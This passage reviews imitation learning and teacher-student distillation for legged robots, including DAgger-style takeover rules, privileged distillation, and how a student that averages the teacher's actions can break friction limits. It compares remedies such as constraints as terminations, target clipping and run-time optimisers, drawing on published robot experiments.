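Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states visited during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. The result applies to the best policy across all rounds. It assumes a strongly convex training loss, unlimited data in each round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

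The table compares the error terms for a robot that makes fifty decisions a second, with ε = 0.001 and u = 5.

| Walking time | Steps | Cloning, T²ε | DAgger, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 s | 500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 20 s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

At 20 seconds, the cloning bound equals the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. Using the same ε for both methods favors DAgger, because its students must also match the teacher in unfamiliar states.

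DAgger's advantage also depends on the teacher's ability to recover from the student's mistakes. If one wrong step topples the robot and the teacher cannot get it up again, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound grows with T² as well.

### Joint angles are never exactly right

Both bounds count any difference from the teacher's action as an error, even 0.201 radians instead of 0.200, so for a walking robot ε would be close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore analyses how far the student's actions are from the teacher's. It proves that the errors of a smooth, deterministic student can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. In an unstable system, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this growth in the worst case.

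Foster, Block and Misra (2024) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that cloning with a logarithmic loss can achieve linear growth in T when the teacher is deterministic and one policy serves every time step. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the proof relies on an error measure that is unattainable for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

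The worst case need not arise in practice. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states and the teacher stabilises the system. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a real quadruped from a few seconds of recorded walking. They argue that so little data is enough partly because a gait repeats.

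### SafeDAgger's rule for who acts

DAgger puts a half-trained student in control, so a robot may fall many times before the student improves. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger to prevent this. The teacher acts when

‖student's action − teacher's action‖² > τ

Computing the teacher's action at every step would take a lot of computation, so a second network learns to predict whether the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions will exceed τ. Only the states it flags enter the training data. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025 for steering commands between −1 and 1, so the teacher takes control when the network predicts a difference of more than 0.05.

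After three rounds, the student could drive the test tracks in a racing simulator by itself without crashing. A student trained only by cloning also succeeded when the teacher could take over, with the teacher driving 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

Like the action-based takeovers discussed earlier, this rule measures disagreement, not danger.

### Learning to trot in simulation

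*Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (Pua and Khadiv, 2024) adapted SafeDAgger to a simulated Solo12, a small quadruped with twelve motorised joints. The robot had to trot forwards at up to 0.3 m/s. The teacher was an MPC that updated its plan 20 times a second, and the student set target joint angles 1,000 times a second.

Their version, LocoSafeDAGGER, replaces the learned prediction of disagreement with fixed limits. The teacher takes over if any of these conditions fails:

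- the centre of mass is between 0.15 m and 1.0 m high
- the body rolls and pitches by no more than 25 degrees
- every hip and knee is within its permitted range, such as −160 to 0 degrees for the front knees.

The student may therefore move differently from the teacher as long as the robot's posture is acceptable. Unlike the Laikago's trigger set, the limits do not include speed, so they may detect a fall late.

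Training proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher makes 100 runs of 1.5 seconds, and the student learns from them by cloning.
2. The student controls the robot for 40 runs of 10 seconds. After a breach, the teacher takes over for at least two seconds.
3. The teacher walks for one more second at the end of each run, which provides useful examples if the student has simply stopped stepping.
4. The teacher's steps join the dataset, and the student retrains on all of it.

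Steps 2 to 4 repeat ten times. Pua and Khadiv compared this method with cloning and with LocoDAGGER, a version of DAgger that gives control to the teacher at random. The teacher's chance of control starts at 100% and is multiplied by 0.5 or 0.8 each round. They trained each method three times, with random disturbances to the robot's starting position.

| | Cloning | LocoDAGGER | LocoSafeDAGGER |
|---|---|---|---|
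| Failed runs during data collection | Not reported | Above 5% in every round after the second, with factor 0.5 | Above 5% only in the first round |
| Success in 5-second tests without the teacher | Just under 90% | Just under 90% with factor 0.5, lower with 0.8 | Just under 90% |
| Following speed commands | Best overall | Worst, especially with factor 0.8 | Close to cloning |
| Resistance to pushes | Weakest | Stronger | Slightly stronger still in most directions |

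LocoSafeDAGGER may have caused more falls than LocoDAGGER despite its lower failure rate, because it made 400 student-controlled runs over ten rounds, while LocoDAGGER made 100 shorter ones. LocoSafeDAGGER would have 16 failures at a 4% failure rate, and LocoDAGGER would have ten at 10%. LocoSafeDAGGER would still be much safer for the time spent walking, with one failure every 250 seconds instead of every 50.

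The two methods also define failure differently. LocoDAGGER's count includes falls while the student is in control, but LocoSafeDAGGER's includes only runs in which the MPC's optimisation diverged. The difference may matter little, because a falling robot would normally breach a limit and trigger a switch to the teacher, whose optimisation would then probably diverge. Cloning avoids failures caused by the student during data collection, since the student never controls the robot, but the student then makes its first mistakes in deployment.

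Pua and Khadiv report that LocoSafeDAGGER's teacher was in control about 10% of the time in every round. The paper doesn't separate takeovers from the extra second of teacher control after each ten-second run. That second alone would account for 9%, so takeovers may have been rare. If the 10% refers only to takeovers, however, the student needed rescuing as often at the end as at the start.

For the push test, they pushed the robot from eight directions under the best policy from each method and looked for the largest impulse from which it recovered at least 80% of the time. The paper shows the impulses only in a plot. The ranking supports collecting recoveries from states that the student reaches, although it compares only one policy per method. The student also fails about one in ten five-second tests on its own training task, so it is not ready to walk without a teacher.

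### Later tests on real robots

The 2024 results come from simulations on flat ground, with complete information about the robot's state. Later work has moved to hardware but has not reported comparable failure counts. Sajja and colleagues trained one network to copy several gaits from an MPC and ran it on a real Unitree Go1. They report how closely the network's predictions match the MPC's but do not report how often the robot fell.

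*CubeDAgger* (2025) describes tests on a real quadruped with a human teacher. With an earlier method that switches control abruptly, the operator had to exaggerate commands to regain control, and the sudden switch then sent the robot into walls before the operator could react. An MPC reacts faster than a person, but Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem when a gait change at takeover made their robot wobble.

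Khadiv's later work with Daneshmand on SafeExplorer does report failed takeovers, but there the student learns mainly by reinforcement learning.

### Copying actions without copying the constraints

A successful student produces actions close to the teacher's in states like those in its training data. In Sajja and colleagues' hardware data, the network explained 97% of the variation in the teacher's joint targets for trotting and 96% for walking. It did not generalise to galloping or pacing, which it was not trained on.

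An MPC checks its planned forces against the friction limit every time it plans, but the student network has no constraint solver and outputs joint targets without any check. If an engineer lowers the friction limit for a wet floor, the MPC's next plan will respect the new value, while the student will keep walking as before until engineers retrain it on new demonstrations.

An MPC is not always a safe teacher. In Youm and colleagues' simulated tests on flat ground, both the MPC and the student trained with DAgger to imitate it fell in 12% of attempts to follow changing speed commands.

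Imitation also gives the student no systematic way to improve on its teacher. Suppose the teacher lifts each foot 4 cm, but the robot needs 6 cm to clear a step. The higher lift would increase the training loss, because the loss measures distance from the teacher rather than success at the task. Zhang and Cho acknowledge this limit and suggest reinforcement learning as a next step.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

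Youm and colleagues took that step. They trained the student with DAgger, then used PPO to improve it on rough simulated terrain, with small updates and limited exploration to preserve the gait. These are the results on a real Mini Cheetah, with ten trials at each step height:

| Controller | 5 cm step | 7.5 cm step | Slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC tuned for the hardware | 100% | 0% | Fell |
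| DAgger only | 0% | 0% | Fell |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 90% | Crossed |
| Reinforcement learning only | 100% | 80% | Failed |

The MPC in the table is a different controller from the student's teacher, which was too slow for the robot. Still, reinforcement learning clearly added abilities that imitation had not provided. Both learned policies in the last two rows were rewarded for following a set pattern of foot contacts. Without that reward, the policies trained with and without imitation did equally well on the steps and both crossed the board, but the one trained without imitation used three times as much energy at 1 m/s.

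Further training can also undo what the student learned from the teacher. In *PreCi*, Jung, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied the same two-stage method to Digit, a full-size humanoid. During reinforcement learning, the student began to swing its feet inwards because this improved its sideways speed control in simulation. On the real robot, it often tripped over its own feet, and the team stopped the speed test at 1.0 m/s for safety.

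Their solution keeps an imitation penalty during reinforcement learning, but changes its weight from state to state:

weight = w · exp(−ż²/σ)

Here ż is the vertical speed of the robot's body, and w and σ are constants. The teacher, a model-based controller but not an MPC, assumes that the body stays at a constant height. When the body moves up or down, that assumption fails, and the penalty on the student for departing from the teacher's action shrinks. At ż² = σ, the penalty has 37% of its full weight.

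On the real Digit, the teacher reached 0.5 m/s, a student with a constant imitation penalty reached 1.1 m/s, and one with the variable penalty reached 1.5 m/s. The student with the variable penalty also crossed a slippery board in all three trials, while the teacher and the student with the constant penalty failed every time. The student with no penalty during reinforcement learning succeeded in two of three, so this test provides little evidence about whether the penalty prevents slips.

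The penalty preserves the teacher's gait where its model is reliable, but it does not enforce a safety limit. When the robot stumbles and its body drops suddenly, its vertical speed is also high, so the student receives the least guidance at that moment. Reducing the guidance makes sense if it would be wrong, but the student must then have learned to recover from falls in simulation.

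## Copying a constrained policy into a student that sees less

The students in the last section had no constraint solver, but most could sense the robot's state about as well as their teachers. In privileged distillation, the most common pipeline for learned walking, the student also has less information than its teacher, which gets values such as ground friction directly from the simulator. If the teacher relies on information the student lacks to stay within a limit, the student may break that limit even when it copies the teacher as closely as possible.

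Researchers accept this gap because training the student directly often fails. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained their student network by reinforcement learning without a teacher, using the same reward as for the teacher. It did not learn to balance and walk, although the same network succeeded when it learned from a privileged teacher. For students that use cameras, computation is a second reason. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) point out that depth images take a lot of computation to render in simulation, whereas terrain heights take little to look up.

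### Matching actions or features

The simplest way to train the student is to penalise any difference between its action and the teacher's:

loss = E‖a_student(o) − a_teacher(s)‖²

Here s is the information the simulator gives the teacher, and o is what the student can sense, often including a history of past readings.

The alternative is to match features. Each policy then has two parts: an encoder, which compresses its inputs into a short list of numbers, z, and an action network, which turns z and the current sensor readings into joint targets. The loss compares the two encoders:

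loss = E‖z_student − z_teacher‖²

The teacher's features serve as fixed targets, so this loss changes only the student's encoder.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses feature matching for a two-legged robot. The inputs to the teacher's encoder include the robot's mass, its forward speed and the forces on its feet. The student's encoder receives only a history of joint and body sensor readings. Both encoders feed the same action network, so if the student's features match the teacher's exactly, its actions will too.

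Equal errors in different features can change the action by very different amounts. Suppose the action network computes 10z₁ + 0.1z₂. An error of 0.1 in z₁ changes the action by 1, while the same error in z₂ changes it by 0.01. With squared losses, feature matching penalises both errors equally and action matching penalises the first 10,000 times as much, but neither loss includes the safety limits.

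### Training teacher and student together

The pipeline usually has two stages, but Dai and colleagues train the teacher and student at the same time. PPO improves the teacher while the student's encoder learns to match the teacher's current features. Removing the teacher lowered the final policy's success rate in simulation from 97.0% to 93.2% with a heavy payload and from 93.6% to 87.4% on slippery ground.

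Those figures include a later stage, which is the paper's main subject. Dai and colleagues collected about 30 minutes of data on the real robot with 20 different policies, used it to adapt a learned model of the robot's motion, and then improved the student by reinforcement learning inside that model. The student's reward penalises high torques and unwanted contacts, but training imposes no separate constraints. Some penalties need quantities that the real robot cannot measure, so a second part of the model, which was trained in simulation and then left unchanged, predicts them. The researchers checked this part's predictions of forward speed and the total reward it produced, but do not report how well it predicts contact forces on the real robot.

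The adapted student succeeded in four of five real trials with a 15 kg payload and in all five on oiled ground, while the original policy failed every time. Dai and colleagues do not report how often the student exceeded any limit. They also do not describe a safety teacher for the data collection, which they hope to make safer in future work.

Joint training can also save simulation time. In the first version of *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the teacher and student have separate networks, and the student trains only on the teacher's replay buffer. The simulator supplies both the exact state and a noisy version at every step. The student receives the noisy version and learns to match the action the current teacher would take in the exact state. A second loss trains the student to choose actions to which the teacher's critic assigns high values.

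The buffer contains the teacher's early mistakes, so it probably covers more situations than recordings of a finished teacher would. But the student never controls the robot during training, so its errors can still compound later, as in behaviour cloning.

Wu and colleagues varied the sensor noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The teacher always received the exact state.

| Largest error in each reading | Teacher's return | Student's return | Shortfall |
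|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,865 | 7,435 | 5% |
| 20% | 7,929 | 7,197 | 9% |
| 30% | 7,912 | 6,735 | 15% |
| 40% | 8,840 | 5,896 | 33% |

The last teacher was unusually good, which explains part of the final jump, but the student's own return also fell steadily as its information got worse. Wu and colleagues set no safety constraints and report only returns, all from simulation.

### How averaging breaks a limit

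A drop in return is a cost to performance. The same lack of information can also cost safety. Suppose a quadruped walks on ground that is icy or dry with equal probability. A foot can push sideways with a force of at most 20 newtons on ice and 40 newtons on dry ground before it slips. The teacher knows which surface it is on and always pushes as hard as the limit allows. The student cannot tell the two apart, so it has to choose one force, a, for both. Its expected squared error is:

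½(a − 20)² + ½(a − 40)²

The expected error is smallest at a = 30 newtons, the average of the teacher's two actions, so more training brings the student's output closer to 30. The student therefore exceeds the limit by 50% every time it steps on ice, even though its teacher never exceeded any limit. The best action that is safe on both surfaces is 20 newtons, but its expected error is 200, compared with 100 for 30 newtons.

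Each violation gets worse as ice gets rarer. If only 5% of the ground is icy, the student pushes with 39 newtons, almost twice the force limit on ice. A cap on the average rate of violations might allow this, because the student exceeds the force limit on only 5% of its steps.

Better sensing helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the student identifies the surface correctly from its sensor history 90% of the time. It then pushes with 22 newtons when the ground seems icy and 38 when it seems dry, and both forces are too much for ice.

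A more cautious teacher could solve this problem. If the teacher used only two-thirds of the available force, it would push with 13.3 newtons on ice and 26.7 on dry ground, and the student's average would be 20, the limit on ice. But the engineer would have to know in advance how much the student will confuse the surfaces, and a student that could tell them apart would use less force than it safely could.

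The problem arises because the limit depends on something the student cannot sense. A motor's torque limit, by contrast, is the same on every surface. If the limit is 3 newton-metres and two torques are both below it, their average is too, so a student that averages the teacher's torques stays within the limit. Distillation is therefore more likely to preserve limits on the robot's motors than limits that depend on the ground.

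### Ending the reward when the robot breaks a limit

Instead of relying on the teacher's actions to convey the constraints, engineers can include constraints in the student's own training. SoloParkour does this with a method that Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, call constraints as terminations. When the robot breaks a limit, it loses a share of all the reward it could still earn. The share, δ, is:

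δ = largest value, over all constraints, of p × min(violation / recent worst violation, 1)

The violation is how far the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it stays within the limit. The recent worst violation is a running average of the largest violation in each batch of training data. The value p sets the maximum loss for that constraint. The algorithm multiplies the reward for the current step and every later step by 1 − δ.

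Suppose a joint with a limit of 3 newton-metres applies 3.6, the recent worst violation is 1.2 and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of its remaining reward. Ten such steps in a row would leave it with 26%. As the policy improves and the recent worst violation shrinks, the same excess torque removes a larger share of the reward.

"Termination" refers only to the reward. The simulated robot keeps walking, so it can learn to get back within its limits. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because a robot facing only penalties would benefit from termination. SoloParkour adds a bonus of 0.5 per step and replaces any negative total with zero.

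Collisions with the knees or body and excessive forces on the feet are hard constraints, with p = 1. The other constraints are soft, and in the CaT experiments their p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard, the robot earned no reward and learned nothing. They suggest that strict enforcement left it too little room to explore.

The method is simple to add to PPO, but it has two weaknesses. Only the constraint with the largest δ counts at each step, so breaking a second, less serious one adds no penalty. It also has no setting for how often the robot may break a limit, unlike a constrained Markov decision process, so the engineer has to adjust p and measure the result.

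CaT measured obstacle clearance and torque violations on a real Solo-12 quadruped. A motion-capture system gave the robot's computer the height of the surrounding ground, so the policy kept the terrain information it had trained with and needed no distillation. The robot cleared 79.4% of the obstacles, and at least one joint exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A second version treated following the speed command as another constraint instead of a reward. It cleared 90.6% of the obstacles but exceeded a torque limit 1.7% of the time.

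### A student with constraints of its own

SoloParkour replaces motion capture with a depth camera mounted on the robot, Solo-12. The robot is 26 cm tall and has weaker motors than most robots used for such tasks. Its 3D-printed shell and exposed electronics can break in a fall, so limits on torque and impact matter in practice.

The teacher trains first, with PPO and constraints as terminations. Its inputs include a height map of the surrounding terrain and the height of any obstacle overhead. It earns reward for moving in the commanded direction, up to the commanded speed. Its constraints cover joint torques, speeds and accelerations, body tilt, collisions and several features of its walking style.

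Chane-Sane and colleagues then record 2 million steps of the finished teacher, this time with depth images, and store them in a replay buffer. The student learns by off-policy reinforcement learning, with half of each training batch drawn from the teacher's buffer and half from the student's own experience. The student has no imitation loss, so it can depart from the teacher wherever a different action leads to more reward.

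The student keeps its own constraint terms. Both buffers store the size of every violation, and the algorithm recalculates δ each time it samples a teacher or student step, because the recent worst violation changes during training.

The ice example shows why these terms could help, but only if the student's own constraints are strict enough. Suppose a force of 20 newtons earns a reward of 1 per step, a force of 40 earns 2, and the rest of the run is worth 50. If pushing with 40 newtons on ice has a δ of 0.25, a student that cannot see the ice loses an average of 0.5 × 0.25 × 50 = 6.25 by doing so, which is more than the 1 it gains, so it will choose 20. But if δ were below 0.04, the extra reward would outweigh the expected loss and the student would choose 40, which is worse than the 30 it would have learned by imitation.

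The critic, which exists only during training, receives the terrain heights rather than the camera images. Chane-Sane and colleagues found this faster and more stable. However, the critic's inputs don't include what the student has seen, so it cannot directly distinguish a student that has already looked at a gap from one that has not. This could make it harder for the student to learn to look before it jumps, one of the behaviours the researchers hoped reinforcement learning would encourage.

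### What the violation rates include

In simulation, the student performed about as well as its teacher at climbing steps, crossing hurdles and crawling under obstacles, and slightly worse at leaping over gaps. Chane-Sane and colleagues compared the student's training method with three ways of distilling the same teacher: DAgger, behaviour cloning, and a network that reconstructs the terrain information from camera images and passes it to the teacher's policy. Students trained with DAgger or cloning often walked into gaps or jumped too weakly to cross them. The third method struggled with crawling and climbing, where obstacles hid part of the terrain from the camera.

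On most obstacles, the student exceeded the torque limit of a joint in its front left leg less than 4% of the time and its body orientation limit less than 10% of the time. At fifty decisions per second, 4% is two time steps per second. The CaT robot's 0.5% is not directly comparable because it was measured on hardware, with different obstacles, and covers every joint.

The distilled students had similar violation rates to SoloParkour's student. This seems to conflict with the ice example, but it is weak evidence of whether the student's own constraints protect it from hazards it cannot see. The limits on torque and body orientation do not depend on hidden terrain, so copying the teacher preserves them fairly well. The published rates also include only runs in which the robot finished the course, so they leave out any run in which a student misjudged a gap and fell into it, which is the kind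 of mistake that hidden information causes.

The effect of the constraints is clearer in a separate test, where the researchers removed them from the student's training but kept the same teacher data. The student completed more of the terrain but broke its limits far more often. Data from a teacher that respected the constraints was not enough to keep the student within them. A student trained only for reward will exceed the limits if doing so helps it climb.

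On the real Solo-12, Chane-Sane and colleagues ran 20 trials for each type of obstacle.

| Task | Obstacle size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climb a step | 40 cm high, 1.5 times the robot's height | 85% |
| Leap over a gap | 35 cm long, 78% of the robot's length | 70% |
| Crawl under an obstacle | 20 cm of clearance | 100% |

They don't report violation rates for these trials, but they do report a safety problem that none of the constraints covered. The policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply, which seems to have damaged them over the course of the experiments. The simulation did not model the batteries, so neither the teacher nor the student was trained to avoid overloading them.

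### Clipping the teacher's targets

A student can also copy outputs that the teacher's robot never carried out. *LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) trained a Unitree Go2 to cross narrow beams with an unknown load on its back. The teacher receives a map of terrain heights, and the student receives a depth image. The software clips every output to between −3 and 3 before converting it into a joint target, so if the teacher's network outputs 5, the robot behaves as though it had output 3. A student that imitates the raw outputs would learn to output 5 too.

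Ren and colleagues therefore clip the teacher's output before comparing it with the student's:

loss = E[ (1/12) · ‖a_student − clip(a_teacher, −3, 3)‖² ]

The 12 is the number of joints. The teacher's training also includes a small penalty for outputs beyond the limits, which discourages such outputs but does not rule them out.

Clipping the teacher's outputs before the student copies them also helps when the student cannot distinguish two situations. Suppose the teacher outputs 5 in one and −1 in the other, both are equally likely, and the software clips the 5 to 3 before the robot moves. A student that copies the raw outputs will settle on their average, 2. This is larger than 1, the average of the movements the robot carried out, because it includes the part of the output that the software discards.

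The remedy is limited because it uses the same range everywhere. In the ice example, clipping the teacher's forces at 40 newtons changes nothing, so the student still outputs 30 newtons. Clipping at 20 makes the student safe on ice but gives up half the available force on dry ground. The range in LOAD also applies to joint targets, so it does not directly limit foot forces or stop a foot from missing the beam.

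Ren and colleagues do not test clipping on its own, but their success rates suggest how much distillation can reduce performance. On an 8 cm beam, the teacher crossed in 95.3% of simulated attempts with 8 kg on one side of its back. The student crossed in about 63%, even with a lighter load of 6 kg. The student reused two of the teacher's modules, which infer the effects of the load from joint and body sensors. The researchers froze both modules during distillation because the student failed to learn when they could change. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from replacing the height map with a camera.

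Ren and colleagues measure safety only by success rate. A failed attempt may mean a fall, a collision, excessive tilt or running out of time, but they don't separate these or report how often the student exceeded joint limits. For the real robot, they give the heaviest loads it carried across, such as 6 kg on a 10 cm beam, but no success rate.

### Enforcing limits while the robot walks

A controller that checks limits at run time can correct the student's actions regardless of what it has learned. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one for a 30 kg six-legged robot. The teacher and student have separate encoders but share the network that outputs joint targets. An optimiser then uses the equations of motion to calculate joint accelerations, foot forces and motor torques, 500 times a second on the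 real robot.

The optimiser handles its tasks in order of priority, and each can use only the freedom that higher priorities leave.

| Priority | Task | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Obey the equations of motion and torque limits | Training and deployment |
| 0 | Keep joints within their range | Deployment |
| 1 | Follow the policy's joint targets | Training and deployment |
| 2 | Stop the feet from slipping and limit foot forces | Deployment |
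| 3 | Keep the body steady | Deployment |

Torque limits and joint ranges take priority over the student's commands, so the optimiser will override the student to enforce them. Limits on slipping depend more on hidden information than the other constraints do, but they are soft and rank below the student's commands. If the student commands a movement that will make a foot slip, the optimiser can redistribute force among the feet, but it will not alter the movement to prevent the slip.

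Wang and colleagues tested their system in simulation with ten attempts on a slope and ten on stairs. They counted three hazards: slips of more than 4 cm, collisions at the joints and torques above 20 newton-metres. RMA is a teacher-student policy without constraints. The model-based controller has the same constraints as Wang and colleagues' system but no learned policy.

| Controller | Slips | Collisions | Excess torque | Slope / stairs success | Top speed |
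|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based controller | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% / failed | 1.8 m/s |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100% / failed | 2.2 m/s |
| RMA | 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% / 100% | 2.4 m/s |
| Student with optimiser | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% / 100% | 2.3 m/s |

The student with the optimiser had three hazards, compared with 14 for RMA, and was only 4% slower. The reductions fit the priorities, as excess torque disappeared and collisions fell by two-thirds, while slips fell only from two to one, a difference that could easily be chance. The model-based controller had the fewest hazards, but it failed on the stairs, so there may have been less opportunity for hazards to occur.

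These are counts of incidents, and one attempt can produce several, so they cannot be compared with the shares of time in the Solo-12 studies. RMA was also trained separately, with its own reward, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues tested the same policy on a real robot with and without the optimiser, on plastic film coated with oil. With the optimiser, the robot reached its target speed of 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds and exceeded no torque limits. With an ordinary joint controller instead, it took one second, then slipped badly, struck a joint and exceeded a torque limit. They do not report repeated trials. The policy had also trained with the optimiser, so removing it put the policy in conditions it had not trained in, as removing a safety filter does.

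An engineer can change a limit on the finished robot without retraining the policy. Reducing the permitted range of the hip joints kept them away from their mechanical stops, but the legs then had to swing faster to maintain speed. When the range was too small, the robot could not reach its commanded speed.

The optimiser still needs the force limit, which depends on friction, and it doesn't receive the friction value either. Wang and colleagues train another network to estimate friction from the sensor history. If that network minimises squared error and its inputs don't distinguish ice from dry ground, it will output the average friction, and the optimiser will allow 30 newtons on ice. The averaging error then affects the estimated limit instead of the student's action. An engineer can avoid this error by setting a low friction value by hand. On the oiled film, lower values reduced slipping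 and lengthened the robot's effective steps.

The table shows both remedies applied to the ice example. It assumes that the optimiser strictly enforces the force limit, which Wang and colleagues' priorities do not guarantee.

| Method | Force on ice (limit 20 N) | Force on dry ground (limit 40 N) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the teacher | 30 N | 30 N |
| Copy targets clipped at 40 N | 30 N | 30 N |
| Copy targets clipped at 20 N | 20 N | 20 N |
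| Optimiser with averaged friction | 30 N | 30 N |
| Optimiser with friction set for ice | 20 N | 20 N |
| Optimiser with correct friction | 20 N | 30 N |

Only the last method is both safe on ice and able to use more than 20 newtons on dry ground, and it requires measuring what the student could not sense. The robot still does not reach the teacher's 40 newtons, because the student never outputs more than 30 and the optimiser can reduce that force but not increase it.
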